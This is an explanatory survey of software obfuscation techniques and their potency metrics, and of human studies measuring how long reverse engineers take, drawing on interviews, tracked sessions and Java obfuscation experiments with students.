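# How long reverse engineering takes: human studies of analysts, obfuscation and AI assistance

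## Reverse engineering, obfuscation and the idea of potency

Reverse engineering software means figuring out how a program works from the form in which its makers shipped it. Programmers write source code, which has meaningful names, comments and a visible structure. For a language such as C, a compiler translates the source code into a file of machine instructions, called a binary. Vendors usually also strip the binary, which removes the names of functions and variables, because the processor doesn't need them. Anyone who wants to understand the program without source code or documentation has to start from this binary.

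Analysts usually read a binary with the help of a disassembler, which turns its bytes into a list of machine instructions, or a decompiler, which produces approximate source code. Decompiled code mostly preserves loops and conditions but gives variables placeholder names such as `v1` and `v2`. Reading this output is static analysis. Dynamic analysis means running the program, often under a debugger, to see, for example, which files it opens, which values pass through memory and which code runs after a wrong password. How much work the analyst faces depends partly on the language. Java programs ship as bytecode, instructions for a machine that exists only in software, and bytecode keeps nearly all the information in the original source. JavaScript reaches the user as source code.

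People reverse engineer software for different reasons. Malware analysts study hostile programs to learn what they do and how to detect them. Vulnerability researchers look for exploitable mistakes in products whose source code they cannot see. Others want to remove a licence check or copy protection, cheat in an online game, or take an algorithm from a competitor's product. Zhang, De Sutter and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Studies on Adversarial Reverse Engineering with Students*, adopt a list of four aims: locating data, locating functionality, extracting a piece of code, and understanding the program. A protection can greatly slow one of these and barely affect another, so the question of how long reverse engineering takes can only be answered for a specific aim.

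All these people have full control over the machine on which the program runs, so they can pause, alter and rerun the program as often as they like. For that reason, De Sutter, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2024) argue in *Evaluation Methodologies in Software Protection Research* that an attacker with enough time and resources will always defeat practical protections. Defenders can realistically aim to make an attack cost more than it brings in, mainly by delaying it. Malware authors likewise need analysis to take long enough for their malware to make money or do its damage first.

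The time between releases is also a natural unit for measuring delay. In *A Taxonomy of Obfuscating Transformations* (1997), Collberg, Thomborson and Low argued that a vendor can accept an obfuscation that will eventually be broken, provided the next version comes out before the attackers' tools catch up, because by then the old version no longer interests a competitor. They admitted that this argument fails for a trade secret that survives several releases.

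### The protections under test

Obfuscation is the rewriting of a program to make it harder to understand while keeping its behaviour the same. Collberg and colleagues require only that the user notice no difference in behaviour, so the obfuscated program may be larger or slower, or even write extra files in the background. They classify transformations according to whether the change affects the code's layout, control flow or data.

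**Identifier renaming** belongs to layout. It replaces the names of classes, variables and functions with meaningless ones.

```
int fuelLeft(Car car) { return car.tank - car.used; }   // before
int a(b c)            { return c.d - c.e; }             // after
```

Renaming adds no run-time overhead and removes the original names. But the program's structure remains, and in Java the names of standard library classes also remain because the obfuscator cannot change them. An analyst can still see where the program opens a network connection and work outwards from there.

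**Opaque predicates** obscure a program's control flow. They are conditions whose outcomes the obfuscator knows but a reader finds hard to work out. The obfuscator puts the real code in the branch that always runs and plausible fake code in the other.

```
if (x*x*(x+1)*(x+1) % 4 == 0) total += price;   // always runs
else total -= 3 * price;                        // never runs
```

Either x or x+1 is even, so the product of their squares is always divisible by four. A reader who misses this has to study the fake branch as if it could run. Harder versions replace the arithmetic with questions about pointers, such as whether two pointers can ever refer to the same object in memory, because static analysis tools cannot answer such questions in general.

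**Control-flow flattening** cuts a function into blocks and routes them all through one dispatcher. Tigress' *Flatten*, a page in the manual of an obfuscator for C programs, illustrates it with a factorial function, which returns 1 when x is 1 and otherwise returns x times the factorial of x−1. In condensed form, the flattened function looks like this, with `next` starting at 4:

```
while (1) switch (next) {
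  case 4: next = (x == 1) ? 3 : 2; break;      case 3: return 1;
  case 2: tmp = fac(x - 1); next = 1; break;   case 1: return x * tmp; }
```

All the blocks now sit side by side, and their order on the page doesn't show the order in which they run. The reader has to trace the values of `next` to recover that order. The tool can also shuffle the blocks and hide those values behind opaque predicates.

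**Merging of variables** obfuscates data by packing two or more variables into one. Arithmetic on the original variables becomes odd-looking arithmetic on the combined one. Collberg and colleagues store two 32-bit numbers, x and y, in the halves of a 64-bit number z, using the rule z = 2³²·y + x.

```
x += 5;   y += 11;              // before
z += 5;   z += 47244640256;     // after: 11 times 2^32
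```

The obfuscator can then combine the two additions into a single `z += 47244640261`, a line with no sign of two separate quantities.

**Moving code to a server** puts the sensitive part out of the attacker's reach. Viticchie, Regano and colleagues study this technique, which they call code splitting, in *Empirical Assessment of the Effort Needed to Attack Programs Protected with Client/Server*. The size of the chunks moved to the server is adjustable.

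```
ok = (scramble(key) == 48213);   // before: runs on the user's machine
ok = ask_server(key);            // after: the comparison runs elsewhere
```

Strictly speaking, this is an alternative to obfuscation, because the attacker cannot read the missing code and has to infer what it does from the data the program sends and receives. The drawback is that the program runs slowly on a poor connection and fails without one.

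**Translation for a custom virtual machine** replaces a function's instructions with a private language, and adds an interpreter for that language to the program. The Tigress manual gives the output for a tiny program that adds one to a variable:

```
x++;                                                   // before
116,24,0,0,0, 3,1,0,0,0, 116,24,0,0,0, 60, 135, 122    // after
```

In this language, 116 means "take the address of a variable", 3 means "take a constant", 60 means "load", 135 means "add" and 122 means "store". The line takes the address of x, takes the number 1, loads the value of x, adds the two and stores the sum. A decompiler shows only the interpreter, a loop that fetches and executes numbers. The analyst has to learn the language before reading the program, and Tigress can choose a different language at random for each function. *XuanJia* (2026), which presents a newer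 tool of this kind, describes the technique as widely adopted for protecting binaries.

Commercial products normally apply several of these protections on top of one another.

### Potency, resilience, stealth and cost

Collberg and colleagues wrote their taxonomy while designing an obfuscator for Java. The user would specify how much obfuscation the program needed and how much slowdown was acceptable, and the tool would apply transformations until it reached the obfuscation target or the slowdown limit. To do this, it needed a score for each transformation, which the taxonomy bases on three qualities.

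Potency is the degree to which a transformation makes the program harder for a human reader to understand. Resilience is how well the transformation withstands an automatic deobfuscator, a tool built to undo it. Resilience combines the time a programmer needs to build such a tool with the time and memory the tool needs to run, and is rated trivial, weak, strong, full or one-way. One-way transformations destroy information. Cost is the extra time and memory that the obfuscated program uses, rated from free (a constant amount) to dear (exponential growth). In 1998 the same three researchers added stealth, which is how well the obfuscated code blends in with the surrounding code. Stealth depends on the host program, so a predicate built on pointers attracts little notice in a program full of pointers.

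The taxonomy rates some of the protections above as follows. It has no entry for control-flow flattening and covers server-side execution separately.

| Transformation | Potency | Resilience | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier renaming | medium | one-way | free |
| Dead code behind opaque predicates | depends on the predicate and nesting depth | depends on the same | depends on the same |
| Merging of variables | low | weak | free |
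| Custom virtual machine | high | strong | costly |

The resilience column is the most outdated. De Sutter (2025), in *A New Framework of Software Obfuscation Evaluation Criteria*, points out that once someone publishes a deobfuscator, others can use it without building their own, so the effort of building it no longer counts towards resilience. He also notes that machine-learning tools can now reconstruct useful variable names. These may not match the originals, but a human reader does not need the originals, so "one-way" no longer describes renaming very well.

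For potency the taxonomy gives a formula:

potency = E(P′)/E(P) − 1

Here P is the original program, P′ is the obfuscated one, and E is a complexity metric, a number computed from the code and meant to represent difficulty. Examples include program length, the number of conditions, the depth of nesting and the number of parameters in a function. Collberg and colleagues borrowed these metrics from software engineering, where developers try to keep them low so that code is easier to maintain. They do not prescribe a particular metric, and they call a transformation potent if the result is above zero.

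An invented licence check has ten lines and a single condition. If E is cyclomatic complexity, which for simple code is the number of conditions plus one, then E(P) = 2. An obfuscator adds two opaque predicates with some dead code behind them. The function now has three conditions, so E(P′) = 4 and the potency is 4/2 − 1 = 1. If the additions also bring the function to 18 lines and E is the number of lines, the potency is 18/10 − 1 = 0.8. These figures measure how much each count increased, and don't predict that an analyst will need twice as long, or 80% longer.

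If the opaque predicates are replaced with `if (5==2)` and `if (1>2)`, the number of conditions stays the same and potency is still 1, but any reader can dismiss both lines at a glance. Collberg and colleagues use these conditions to show that potency alone is not enough. They introduce resilience because a simple tool can delete such code, but resilience concerns tools and does not connect the potency value to a person's difficulty.

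The formula can also underestimate potency. Renaming every identifier in the licence check leaves the number of conditions and lines unchanged, so the formula gives a potency of zero. The taxonomy itself rates renaming as medium, which is sensible because names give a reader a great deal of information. Collberg and colleagues discuss a similar problem with arrays. Flattening a two-dimensional array into one dimension seems to lower the complexity metric, but it also removes a structure that the programmer chose for a reason.

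The definition concerns human difficulty, but the formula measures only code, so it doesn't show whether people are in fact slower. De Sutter adds that researchers dispute these metrics even for ordinary programs, and that with a binary it is unclear whether to measure the defender's source, the disassembly or the output of the attacker's preferred decompiler. In *Empirical assessment of the code comprehension effort needed to attack programs protected*, Regano and Basile (2026) report a correlation between code metrics and the likelihood of a successful attack, which is some evidence for the metrics.

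Later definitions moved away from counting. In 2009 Jasvir Nagra and Collberg called an obfuscation potent if it makes at least one analysis harder and none easier, whether a person or a tool carries out the analysis. De Sutter gives an example of a useful obfuscation that fails this test. It cuts one analysis from 10 seconds to 5 and lengthens another from 2 seconds to 8. The attacker's quickest route now takes 5 seconds instead of 2, which helps the defender, but the obfuscation doesn't count as potent because one analysis became easier. In their survey, De Sutter and colleagues instead use potency for the protection of the secret and resilience for the protection's ability to survive an attack on itself. The older usage, in which potency concerns people and resilience concerns tools, remains common and is more useful for reading experiments with human subjects.

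### Measuring people instead of code

Researchers can test directly whether an obfuscation slows people down by giving some participants the clear program and others the obfuscated one. Ceccato, Di Penta and colleagues (2008) set out to do this in *Towards Experimental Evaluation of Code Obfuscation Techniques* because earlier assessments had relied mainly on code metrics, the theoretical difficulty of static analysis, or the output of deobfuscators. They wanted to measure the effect size, meaning how much more effort the obfuscated version requires.

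Experiments of this kind record whether participants succeed, usually as a yes or no, and how long they take. Ceccato and colleagues asked questions with only one correct answer and, when the task was to change the program, ran test cases on the result. Their participants wrote down when they started and stopped each task. *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension* (2026) used a survey page that timed each answer in seconds.

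Either number can be misleading by itself. A participant who gives up after five minutes has a short time but hasn't completed the task. One who is still working when the session ends has a censored time, so the researcher knows only that the task takes longer than that. If researchers average only the times of successful participants, they leave out the people whom the obfuscation stopped.

A third measure, correct tasks per minute, therefore combines the two. Viticchié, Regano and colleagues (2017), in *Assessment of Source Code Obfuscation Techniques*, used a version of it, successful attacks per unit of time. Suppose ten people each spend 20 minutes on a task with clear code, and eight get it right. That is 8 correct tasks in 200 minutes, or 0.04 per minute. Ten others each spend 40 minutes on the obfuscated version and four succeed, which is 4 in 400 minutes, or 0.01 per minute. Success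 has halved and time has doubled, so the rate has fallen to a quarter. The rate is a fair summary of the defender's gain, but it doesn't show whether people became slower or failed more often, so a careful study reports the success rate and the time as well. Another advantage of measuring time rather than counting conditions is that researchers can compare times with and without AI assistance.

Few studies of software protection measure how human subjects perform. De Sutter and colleagues began with 1,491 papers on software protection, kept the 571 that fitted their criteria, and recorded 113 features of how each one evaluated its claims. They list 21 papers in which researchers assessed human subjects' performance (another count in the same survey gives 20, or 3.5%). The list leaves out papers that only describe how somebody used a tool.

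This neglect extends to measuring strength in general. Of the 495 surveyed papers that implemented a protection, 245 measured its overhead, 199 measured potency in some form, and 125, or a quarter, didn't measure strength at all. Fifty-nine papers measured code complexity, and 24 measured human effort or success. Experiments with people are rarer because they need volunteers, training and tasks that fit into an afternoon, whereas timing a program can be automated and left to run overnight.

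Those constraints have limited the existing experiments. By the survey's count, only three involved professional security experts, and only five of the 21 papers describe experiments that lasted a working day or more. Most of the others had students work on small programs, often with a single protection where a commercial product would have several. De Sutter and colleagues consider it an open question whether such results apply to real attacks.

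Zhang and colleagues later reviewed the same 21 papers and found that two did not concern reverse engineering. They then widened the search to include malware analysis and interviews with practitioners. After removing duplicate reports of the same experiment, they had 31 distinct studies, 14 of which set out to measure how strong a protection is.

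## How expert reverse engineers work: interviews and tracked sessions

In most experiments on obfuscation, participants answer a question about a small program. Professional analysts more often start with a large program and don't know which part of it matters. How well a timed experiment reflects real work therefore depends on what analysts spend their time doing. Researchers have studied this by interviewing analysts, watching them work and logging which parts of the code they read.

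### Replaying a finished job

In *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes*, Votipka, Rabin and colleagues (2019) interviewed 16 experienced reverse engineers. All had at least three years of experience, and one had 21. Eleven mainly looked for vulnerabilities, four analysed malware and one did both. Each participant chose an interesting program they had recently reverse engineered and repeated their original steps over a video call, using the same tools and including the dead ends. All shared their screens except one, who had technical difficulties. As they worked, the interviewer, who had six years of professional reverse engineering experience, asked why they had chosen a function, what they expected to find there and how they checked it. The interviews lasted 70 minutes on average.

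The original jobs had taken between several hours and several weeks, so the researchers had participants replay them. A replay shows the steps but not how long they originally took, because participants who already know the answer move through them much faster. People also forget some of what they did. Three participants could not show confidential work, so they demonstrated on a practice program and explained what they would do differently on a larger one. The counts below include only participants who mentioned or showed a habit, so others may have it too.

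The participants worked in broadly the same way, whether they were looking for vulnerabilities or analysing malware. Votipka and colleagues divide the process into three phases: overview, sub-component scanning and focused experimentation.

In the overview, the analyst asks what the program broadly does and where to look first. None of the 16 analysts knew beforehand how their program was organised. They might guess that a messaging app encrypts its messages, but not which encryption library it uses or where in the code the encryption happens. Fifteen began by listing the program's text strings and its API calls, the requests it makes to the operating system and to libraries. Seven also ran the program to see how it behaved. One of them ran the free version of an application and saw a pop-up about limited features. He found nowhere to type an access code, so he guessed that the program checked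 its licence over the internet. He then searched the disassembly for the pop-up's text, expecting to find the check nearby.

Many malware samples are packed, meaning they store their code scrambled and unscramble it only when they run, so the analyst must first unpack them to read the strings and API calls. Five participants said they sometimes skip the overview and go straight to the main function when it is clear where the interesting behaviour starts.

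Developers who maintain ordinary software seldom need an overview, because they can usually tell from the bug report or feature request which part of the code to open. They may also have documentation, or colleagues who wrote the program.

During sub-component scanning, the analyst asks how particular parts of the program work. Participants skimmed the functions that had looked promising in the overview. One avoided reading line by line because "it's really easy to get caught in the weeds". They looked for beacons, which are familiar patterns that let an experienced reader guess what code does without working through it. Fifteen participants relied on API calls, 15 on strings, 13 on the shape of the control flow, 11 on constants and 11 on variable names. One malware analyst examined a function that contained the addresses of several well-known websites, followed by calls that open a network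 connection. The function returned a non-zero value if a connection succeeded. He concluded that the malware was checking whether it had internet access, which he had seen other malware do.

Scanning can also answer quite exact questions. One participant wanted to know whether a program could read a piece of memory before anything had been stored in it. In simplified form, the code looked like this:

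```
int x;                              // space reserved, no value yet
if (id_alloc(&x) == -1) exit();     // should put a value in x
use(x);
```

If some route through `id_alloc` does not write to `x`, the last line might use whatever was already in memory. He followed each of the four routes from the bottom up and dropped it as soon as he saw a write to `x`, which eliminated two. The other two returned −1, which makes the program exit before it reaches the last line. He had therefore ruled out the flaw he hoped for without understanding most of the function.

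Identifier renaming leaves many API calls readable, so it hinders analysts who navigate by those calls less than analysts who depend on identifier names. The participants also coped with missing names by using clues that ordinary programmers seldom need. Eight looked at which machine instructions the compiler had chosen, for instance to work out what type of data a variable held.

Focused experimentation begins once the analyst has a hypothesis specific enough to test. Thirteen participants ran the program under chosen conditions, 12 of them in a debugger. One had concluded from reading the code that the program would reach a suspicious section only if it had two input files with a particular string in the first line. She created the files, ran the program and inspected memory when it reached that section. Another analyst suspected that a piece of malware used Blowfish, a published encryption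 method. He downloaded an open-source version, compared its structure with the malware's code, and then ran both on a file full of zeros to check whether the outputs matched. The results raise new questions, so analysts go back to scanning and repeat the cycle until they reach their goal.

The first two phases relied mainly on static analysis and the third mainly on dynamic analysis. When they switched, fourteen participants had to transfer information such as memory addresses by hand between a disassembler and a debugger. One participant stayed with static analysis because changing tools seemed daunting. A participant who was studying software from a cheap camera read the disassembly instead of running the program, because emulating the camera's hardware would have taken a while to set up.

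Nine participants read code line by line at some point, usually because there was little code or because other methods would have taken more effort. Votipka and colleagues never saw anyone read more than 50 lines this way.

Experience mattered most in deciding where to look. Participants compared what they saw with programs they had worked on before, and used rules of thumb when nothing matched. One participant opened the largest functions first. Another avoided any function that the program calls from a hundred places, since it is probably an error check that the compiler added.

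### Recording what people look at

Interviews can establish that experts read selectively, but they can't measure how much code experts skip. To measure this, Mantovani, Aonzo and colleagues built a website for *RE-Mind* that resembles an ordinary disassembler. It lists functions on the left and shows the selected function on the right as a graph of basic blocks, which are short runs of instructions that the processor always executes from top to bottom. The site blurs every block except the one under the mouse pointer, so people have to point at a block to read it. The server records when they enter and leave each block, which functions they open, which links they follow, and what they rename or comment on. The researchers ignored visits shorter than half a second, because the pointer might only have been passing over the block. Eye tracking would have given similar information, but few experts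 are willing to sit in a laboratory with their heads still for several hours.

After an optional warm-up, participants worked on two programs written in C, without function names or obfuscation. Each prints a success message under a certain condition, and participants had to describe the input that produces it. The first program is a server that counts the clients that connect and prints the message when the count reaches three. The second takes a list of numbers and a letter. The letter *a* adds up the numbers, *r* prints them in reverse, and *s* prints the success message if the list is sorted and has at least four elements. The researchers also added functions that were irrelevant to the answer, three of the six in the first program and five of the 14 in the second. The two programs had 155 blocks in total, 94 of them on the way to a solution.

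The site had no decompiler, debugger or list of strings. Its users therefore could not begin with strings, as nearly all of Votipka's participants did, or test hypotheses with the dynamic methods those participants preferred. They were left mostly with the middle phase, scanning and reading disassembled code.

The participants were students who had taken reverse engineering courses at three universities and players from nine leading teams in capture-the-flag contests, where competitors solve security puzzles. Ninety-five people responded, but the comparison below includes only the 72 who solved both programs.

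| Both programs together | 33 experts | 39 novices |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time | 92 minutes | 340 minutes |
| Range of times | 24–172 minutes | 178–941 minutes |
| Blocks never viewed (median) | 24 | 6 |
| Block visits (mean) | 1,368 | 4,326 |
| Blocks viewed only once, for under two seconds | 22% | 7% |
| Comments written (mean) | 24 | 11 |
| Variables renamed (mean) | 19 | 7 |
| Functions renamed (mean) | 12 | 2 |

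The 3.7-fold gap in time needs careful interpretation because Mantovani and colleagues used time to divide the groups. Before starting, participants said whether they reverse engineered programs never, sometimes, often or usually. The slowest person who answered "often" or "usually" took 172 minutes, and the researchers made that time the boundary. Anyone faster counted as an expert, whatever they had said about their experience. The two groups' time ranges therefore don't overlap, and a statistical test of the difference adds little.

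The answers about experience give a fairer comparison, because participants gave them before anyone knew how long they would take. Those who answered "never" averaged 301 minutes, those who answered "sometimes" 233, those who answered "often" 86, and those who answered "usually" 40. More experience therefore went with much shorter times, although the 40-minute average comes from only three people.

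The experts' times also varied more than sixfold, from 27 to 171 minutes in the published list of individual results, even though everyone had the same programs and interface. (The 24 minutes in the table above comes from the paper's text, which doesn't quite agree with the list.) An experiment that compares two small groups of experts can easily show a difference in time just because one group happened to include faster people.

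### Skipping code and rereading it

Experts skipped more code than beginners did. The five fastest experts viewed 60% to 80% of the second program's blocks before finishing it, while the five slowest viewed 80% to 100%. Mantovani and colleagues consider the ability to recognise and ignore irrelevant code one of the essential differences between experienced people and beginners.

But skipping accounts for only a small part of the experts' time advantage in these two programs, and most of it came from code that everyone had to understand. In the second program, the median times for each function add up to 57 minutes for experts and 210 for novices. Only about 13 minutes of that 153-minute gap came from the five irrelevant functions, on which both groups spent between 8% and 9% of their time. In the first program, irrelevant functions account for about 14 minutes of a 111-minute gap. Skipping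 would presumably matter far more in a commercial program with thousands of functions, most of them irrelevant, but Mantovani and colleagues did not test one.

Novices lost time in the relevant code by returning to blocks they had already visited. On a first visit, novices spent about as long on a block as experts did (1.3 seconds versus 1.5). By the end, the typical novice had spent 73 seconds per block and the typical expert 16. Some of the largest differences were in familiar routines. Experts spent a median of 4.7 minutes on a function that only checks whether the user has typed whole numbers, while novices spent 22.9 minutes.

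The number of instructions in a block correlated only weakly with the total time people spent on it, at about 0.3 in both groups. Mantovani and colleagues found 20 blocks that slowed several novices but not experts, and 16 of those had fewer than six instructions. Many contained an uncommon instruction or required the reader to picture how data was laid out in memory. These results weaken the case for the complexity metrics in the potency formula, several of which grow with the amount of code. A protection that adds a few unfamiliar instructions could slow a beginner more than one that adds many ordinary ones.

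Most experts and most novices started at the main function and followed the calls forward. On the first program, 27 experts and 33 novices did so, while six experts and two novices began at the success message and worked backwards. Four novices on the first program and eight on the second went through the functions one after another, regardless of how they were connected. No expert did this on either program. Mantovani and colleagues found no statistically significant link between the order people chose and the time they took.

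They also checked whether people surveyed the whole program first. Earlier research on ordinary source code found that programmers typically go through 70% of the code in the first 30% of their time. Only 36% of the experts did that, compared with 69% of the novices, and the fastest experts worked through the code steadily from the start. This seems to contradict Votipka's finding that all participants wanted an overview. The size of the programs probably explains the difference, since there is little to survey in a program with six or 14 functions. The blurring also made it harder to glance quickly at the code.

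At a fork in the code, both groups first opened the block nearer on the screen in nearly nine cases out of ten. Layout can therefore also affect the order in which people read code, which is a problem for any experiment that compares two tools with different layouts.

Experts wrote more comments and renamed more variables and functions, but none of those differences was statistically significant. Mantovani and colleagues suspect that names are more useful in larger programs or when several people work together. That would fit the interviews, in which 14 of the 16 participants renamed variables and 14 took notes.

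### Knowing when to stop

Several years earlier, Bryant (2012) had combined interviews with observation in *Understanding How Reverse Engineers Make Sense of Programs from Assembly Language Representations*. The five experts he interviewed worked for the US government or its contractors and had six to 12 years of experience. From their answers he derived eight goals, including finding out what the analysis is for, seeing how the program uses the operating system, and labelling functions once their purpose is clear. Another goal was to finish quickly, which all five experts mentioned and ranked above understanding the program in detail, because their time is expensive. They commonly ignored large parts of a program that were irrelevant to the client's question.

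A completion time therefore means little unless we know what the analyst had to find out before stopping. An analyst who only needs to know whether a program sends data over the network may finish long before one who has to describe everything it does.

Bryant also watched four less experienced people, with an average of 1.5 years in reverse engineering, think aloud while working on a practice program called Angler. The program asks for a name and a serial number, and participants had to work out the rule that links them and outline a program that generates valid serial numbers. Bryant divided the task into eight steps, and nobody completed it. When the sessions ended, one participant was on the second step, one was on the third, one was on the sixth, and one had just begun the seventh.

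The participants got stuck in different places. The one who reached the third step had gone into a Windows function and, apparently without noticing, spent most of the session analysing how it handled file names. The one who got furthest listed the program's API calls, picked out the call that reads text from a box on the screen, and soon found the routine that checks the serial number. Translating that routine, a long series of checks spread over 27 blocks, was the slow part. If Bryant had started everyone at the right routine, it would have saved the participant stuck in the Windows function most of the session, but it would have saved the other very little time.

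Malware analysts start choosing what to ignore before they open a program. In *An Inside Look into the Practice of Malware Analysis*, Yong Wong, Landen and colleagues (2021) interviewed 21 analysts from 18 companies, with an average of six years' experience. Most handled between five and 20 samples a week. They gave low priority to variants of previously analysed malware, and ten put newer samples first.

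How far the analysts went with a sample, and therefore how long it could take them, depended on their purpose. One analyst mainly extracted web addresses and file fingerprints to put on a blocklist, which often required little more than listing strings. Twelve looked for malicious behaviour, for example to write rules that detect it. Seven studied the methods of the attackers behind the malware, and some of these built programs that imitated the malware to collect information from the attackers' servers.

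Most of these analysts began by running the sample in a sandbox, an isolated machine that records what a program does, or by extracting easily readable information from the file. They turned to detailed static analysis later, often because the sample had not shown its malicious behaviour. Votipka's participants tended to go from static to dynamic analysis instead. The difference may partly come from the questions, because Yong Wong and colleagues asked how analysts handled samples from start to finish, while Votipka's participants replayed the investigation of a single program.

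Running a sample can also spare the analyst from reading obfuscated code. Seven analysts unpacked malware by letting it unscramble itself. Obfuscation that makes code very hard to read may add almost no work for such an analyst, unless the malware also detects the sandbox and hides its behaviour. Still, seven analysts called unpacking time-consuming, and three said it taught them nothing useful about the malware itself.

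For the follow-up study *Comparing Malware Evasion Theory with Practice* (2024), Yong Wong, Landen and colleagues invited 27 people to interviews about which of these evasive techniques expert analysts find hard, and why. The study covered obfuscation as well as tricks aimed at sandboxes, disassemblers and debuggers. The more often malware combines these techniques, the less we can learn from experiments on obfuscation alone about how much malware authors delay analysts.

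### Rewriting a program until it matches

It is hard to tell when someone has understood a program. In *Decomperson*, Burk, Pagani and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by asking people to write source code that compiles to exactly the same machine instructions as the original, so that a computer could check whether they had finished.

In a 24-hour online contest in November 2020, players tried to reproduce 23 small programs in five programming languages. They typed source code into a web page, which compiled it and highlighted every difference from the target program, usually within two seconds. They could also use any other tools. The contest drew 35,530 submissions from 188 people, most of them students or hobbyists. Of those people, 91 achieved at least one perfect match. Counting at most one per team for each program, there were 329 perfect solutions.

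The stored submissions show that players first wrote a rough outline of the whole program so that it would compile, then worked on one function at a time until it matched or they got stuck. In 82% of the compilable submissions that the researchers could classify, the player had changed only one function since the previous attempt. A typical change affected about five lines. Burk and colleagues compare these small edits to the experiments in Votipka's third phase, with each edit testing a guess about the original source. In programs with three or more functions, 46% of the successful players tackled the main function first and 29% left it until last. Beginners and experts did not differ significantly in the order they chose.

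Players in the contest had little reason to search for the functions that mattered, because the starter code typically contained an empty version of each function they had to reconstruct. Burk and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements may not capture the skill of skimming a large program to decide where to look.

The contest also required work that an ordinary analyst would not do. Someone can understand a function completely and still struggle to make the compiler produce the same instructions. In one challenge, a Go program that draws a mathematical pattern, the two leading teams passed every behaviour test and matched at least 90% of the instructions, but neither got an exact match. Details as small as explicitly setting some variables to zero held one team back. An analyst who only wanted to know what the program did could have stopped much earlier.

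### What a short test leaves out

A participant who receives one short function and a question about it skips much of the expert's work, because somebody else has already found the function and decided that it matters. The remaining task is close to line-by-line reading, which Votipka's participants limited to 50 lines or fewer.

Testing an obfuscation only on the relevant function can make its effect look too large or too small. Suppose an analyst needs ten hours for a job, six to find the relevant code and four to understand it. An obfuscation that doubles only the time for understanding adds four hours. A test on the relevant function alone would show a 100% increase, but the whole job takes 40% longer. Now suppose the obfuscation also hides the strings and API calls the analyst used to find the function, and the search takes 12 hours instead of six. The whole job then takes 20 hours,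 ten more than without obfuscation, but the test would still show only the four extra hours of understanding. It would also miss most of the benefit of using a language model to find which function to open first.

The six and four hours are invented figures, because none of these researchers measured how professionals divide their time between finding code and understanding it. The session logs from *RE-Mind* come closest, but the programs in that study were too small to need much searching. Short tests probably omit a large part of the effort, but nobody yet knows how much.

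The studies also differ in whether they give times that later researchers can use.

| Study | What it offers on time | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| Mantovani and colleagues | Individual completion times, and time per function and block | Baseline for reading small, unobfuscated programs in disassembly |
| Burk and colleagues | A log of submissions during a 24-hour contest | Time to reproduce a program exactly, including struggles with the compiler |
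| Bryant | Four unfinished sessions | Censored times only |
| Votipka and colleagues | Participants' estimates, from several hours to weeks | Rough scale of real jobs |
| Yong Wong and colleagues | Samples per week | Rough workload, not time per task |

The malware analysts' weekly counts of five to 20 samples would allow two to eight hours per sample in a 40-hour week. This average is a poor guide to how long any particular task takes, because analysts have other duties and may dismiss one sample in minutes and spend days on another. Fifteen of them also reported running samples for less than five minutes, but that covers only the malware's time in the sandbox and doesn't measure how long the analyst works.

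Mantovani and colleagues provide the most usable times, but their averages cover only people who solved both programs, so they probably understate how long the tasks would take everyone who tried. The blurred display also slowed people down. They published the website and the programs, so another team could repeat the tasks with AI assistance. That team would have to keep the blurring and the ban on decompilers and debuggers, or it could mistake the benefit of a better interface for the benefit of AI.

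Times from short tests can also be mistaken for the time it takes to reverse engineer a whole program. Votipka and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people needed 39 minutes on average to answer common malware-analysis questions about pieces of decompiled code shorter than 150 lines. Their own participants had spent hours or weeks on whole programs.

Tracking could also make obfuscation experiments more informative. Mantovani and colleagues note that earlier studies of how people attack protected code, including one with professional testers, could not record behaviour in such detail, and they suggest using the blurred interface to do so. Researchers could then see whether people took longer because they reread the same protected block or because they spent an hour in the wrong function.

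## Experiments on Java programs: renamed identifiers against opaque predicates

*A family of experiments to assess the effectiveness and efficiency* (Ceccato, Di Penta and colleagues, 2013) measured how much time an obfuscation adds, which interviews and session logs don't show. In it, 74 students at four universities attacked two small Java programs. The study tested identifier renaming and opaque predicates, which are conditions that guard fake code. Each student took part in one of five experiments, each comparing two versions of the code.

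| Experiment | Students | Versions compared |
|---|---|---|
| I | 10 master's students, Trento | clear and renamed |
| II | 22 PhD students, Turin | clear and renamed |
| III | 16 master's students, Sannio | clear and opaque predicates |
| IV | 13 other master's students, Trento | renamed and opaque predicates |
| V | 13 bachelor's students, East London | renamed and opaque predicates |

The plan and some early results appeared in 2008. In 2009, Ceccato, Di Penta and colleagues reported on experiments I and II in *The Effectiveness of Source Code Obfuscation*.

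### The programs and the tasks

One program was a two-player car-racing game. Its client, the part that runs on the player's machine, had 14 classes and 1,215 lines of code. The other was a chat program whose client had 13 classes and 1,030 lines. Renaming identifiers left both lengths unchanged. Opaque predicates and the fake code behind them increased the game client to 3,783 lines and the chat client to 3,642.

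Like real attackers, the students received code decompiled from Java bytecode, so "clear" code means decompiled code without obfuscation. They worked in Eclipse, a programming environment with a debugger and a command that renames an identifier everywhere it occurs. They also had a short description of each program and could run it as often as they liked.

Each program came with two comprehension tasks and two change tasks. For the game, the students had to find the width in pixels of the entrance to the refuelling area in one comprehension task, and stop the fuel from running down in one change task. The chat tasks were similar. In one, the students had to make the client send messages to a room that the user had not entered.

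The students worked in two sessions of two hours each. One group attacked the clear version of the game in the first session and the renamed version of the chat client in the second, and three other groups did the remaining combinations of program, version and order. In this counterbalanced design, every student worked on both versions but never saw the same program twice, and practice from the first session helped both versions equally often. In experiments I and II, the researchers also used exam grades to spread stronger and weaker students evenly across the groups. Before the sessions, all the students attended lectures on obfuscation and practised on an unobfuscated program.

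### How many tasks the students got right

| Experiment | Comprehension tasks correct | Change tasks correct |
|---|---|---|
| I | clear 11 of 18, renamed 8 of 20 | clear 15 of 18, renamed 8 of 20 |
| II | clear 23 of 38, renamed 27 of 44 | clear 33 of 38, renamed 24 of 40 |
| III | clear 20 of 32, opaque 19 of 28 | clear 21 of 32, opaque 22 of 28 |
| IV | renamed 8 of 22, opaque 13 of 25 | renamed 6 of 8, opaque 9 of 12 |
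| V | renamed 12 of 24, opaque 12 of 24 | renamed 0 of 17, opaque 2 of 21 |

Ceccato and colleagues called a difference significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. Obfuscation did not significantly change the number of correct answers in comprehension tasks in any of the five experiments. The PhD students in Turin got 61% right on both versions. In experiment I the share fell from 61% to 40%, but 38 answers in total were too few to distinguish a real drop from chance.

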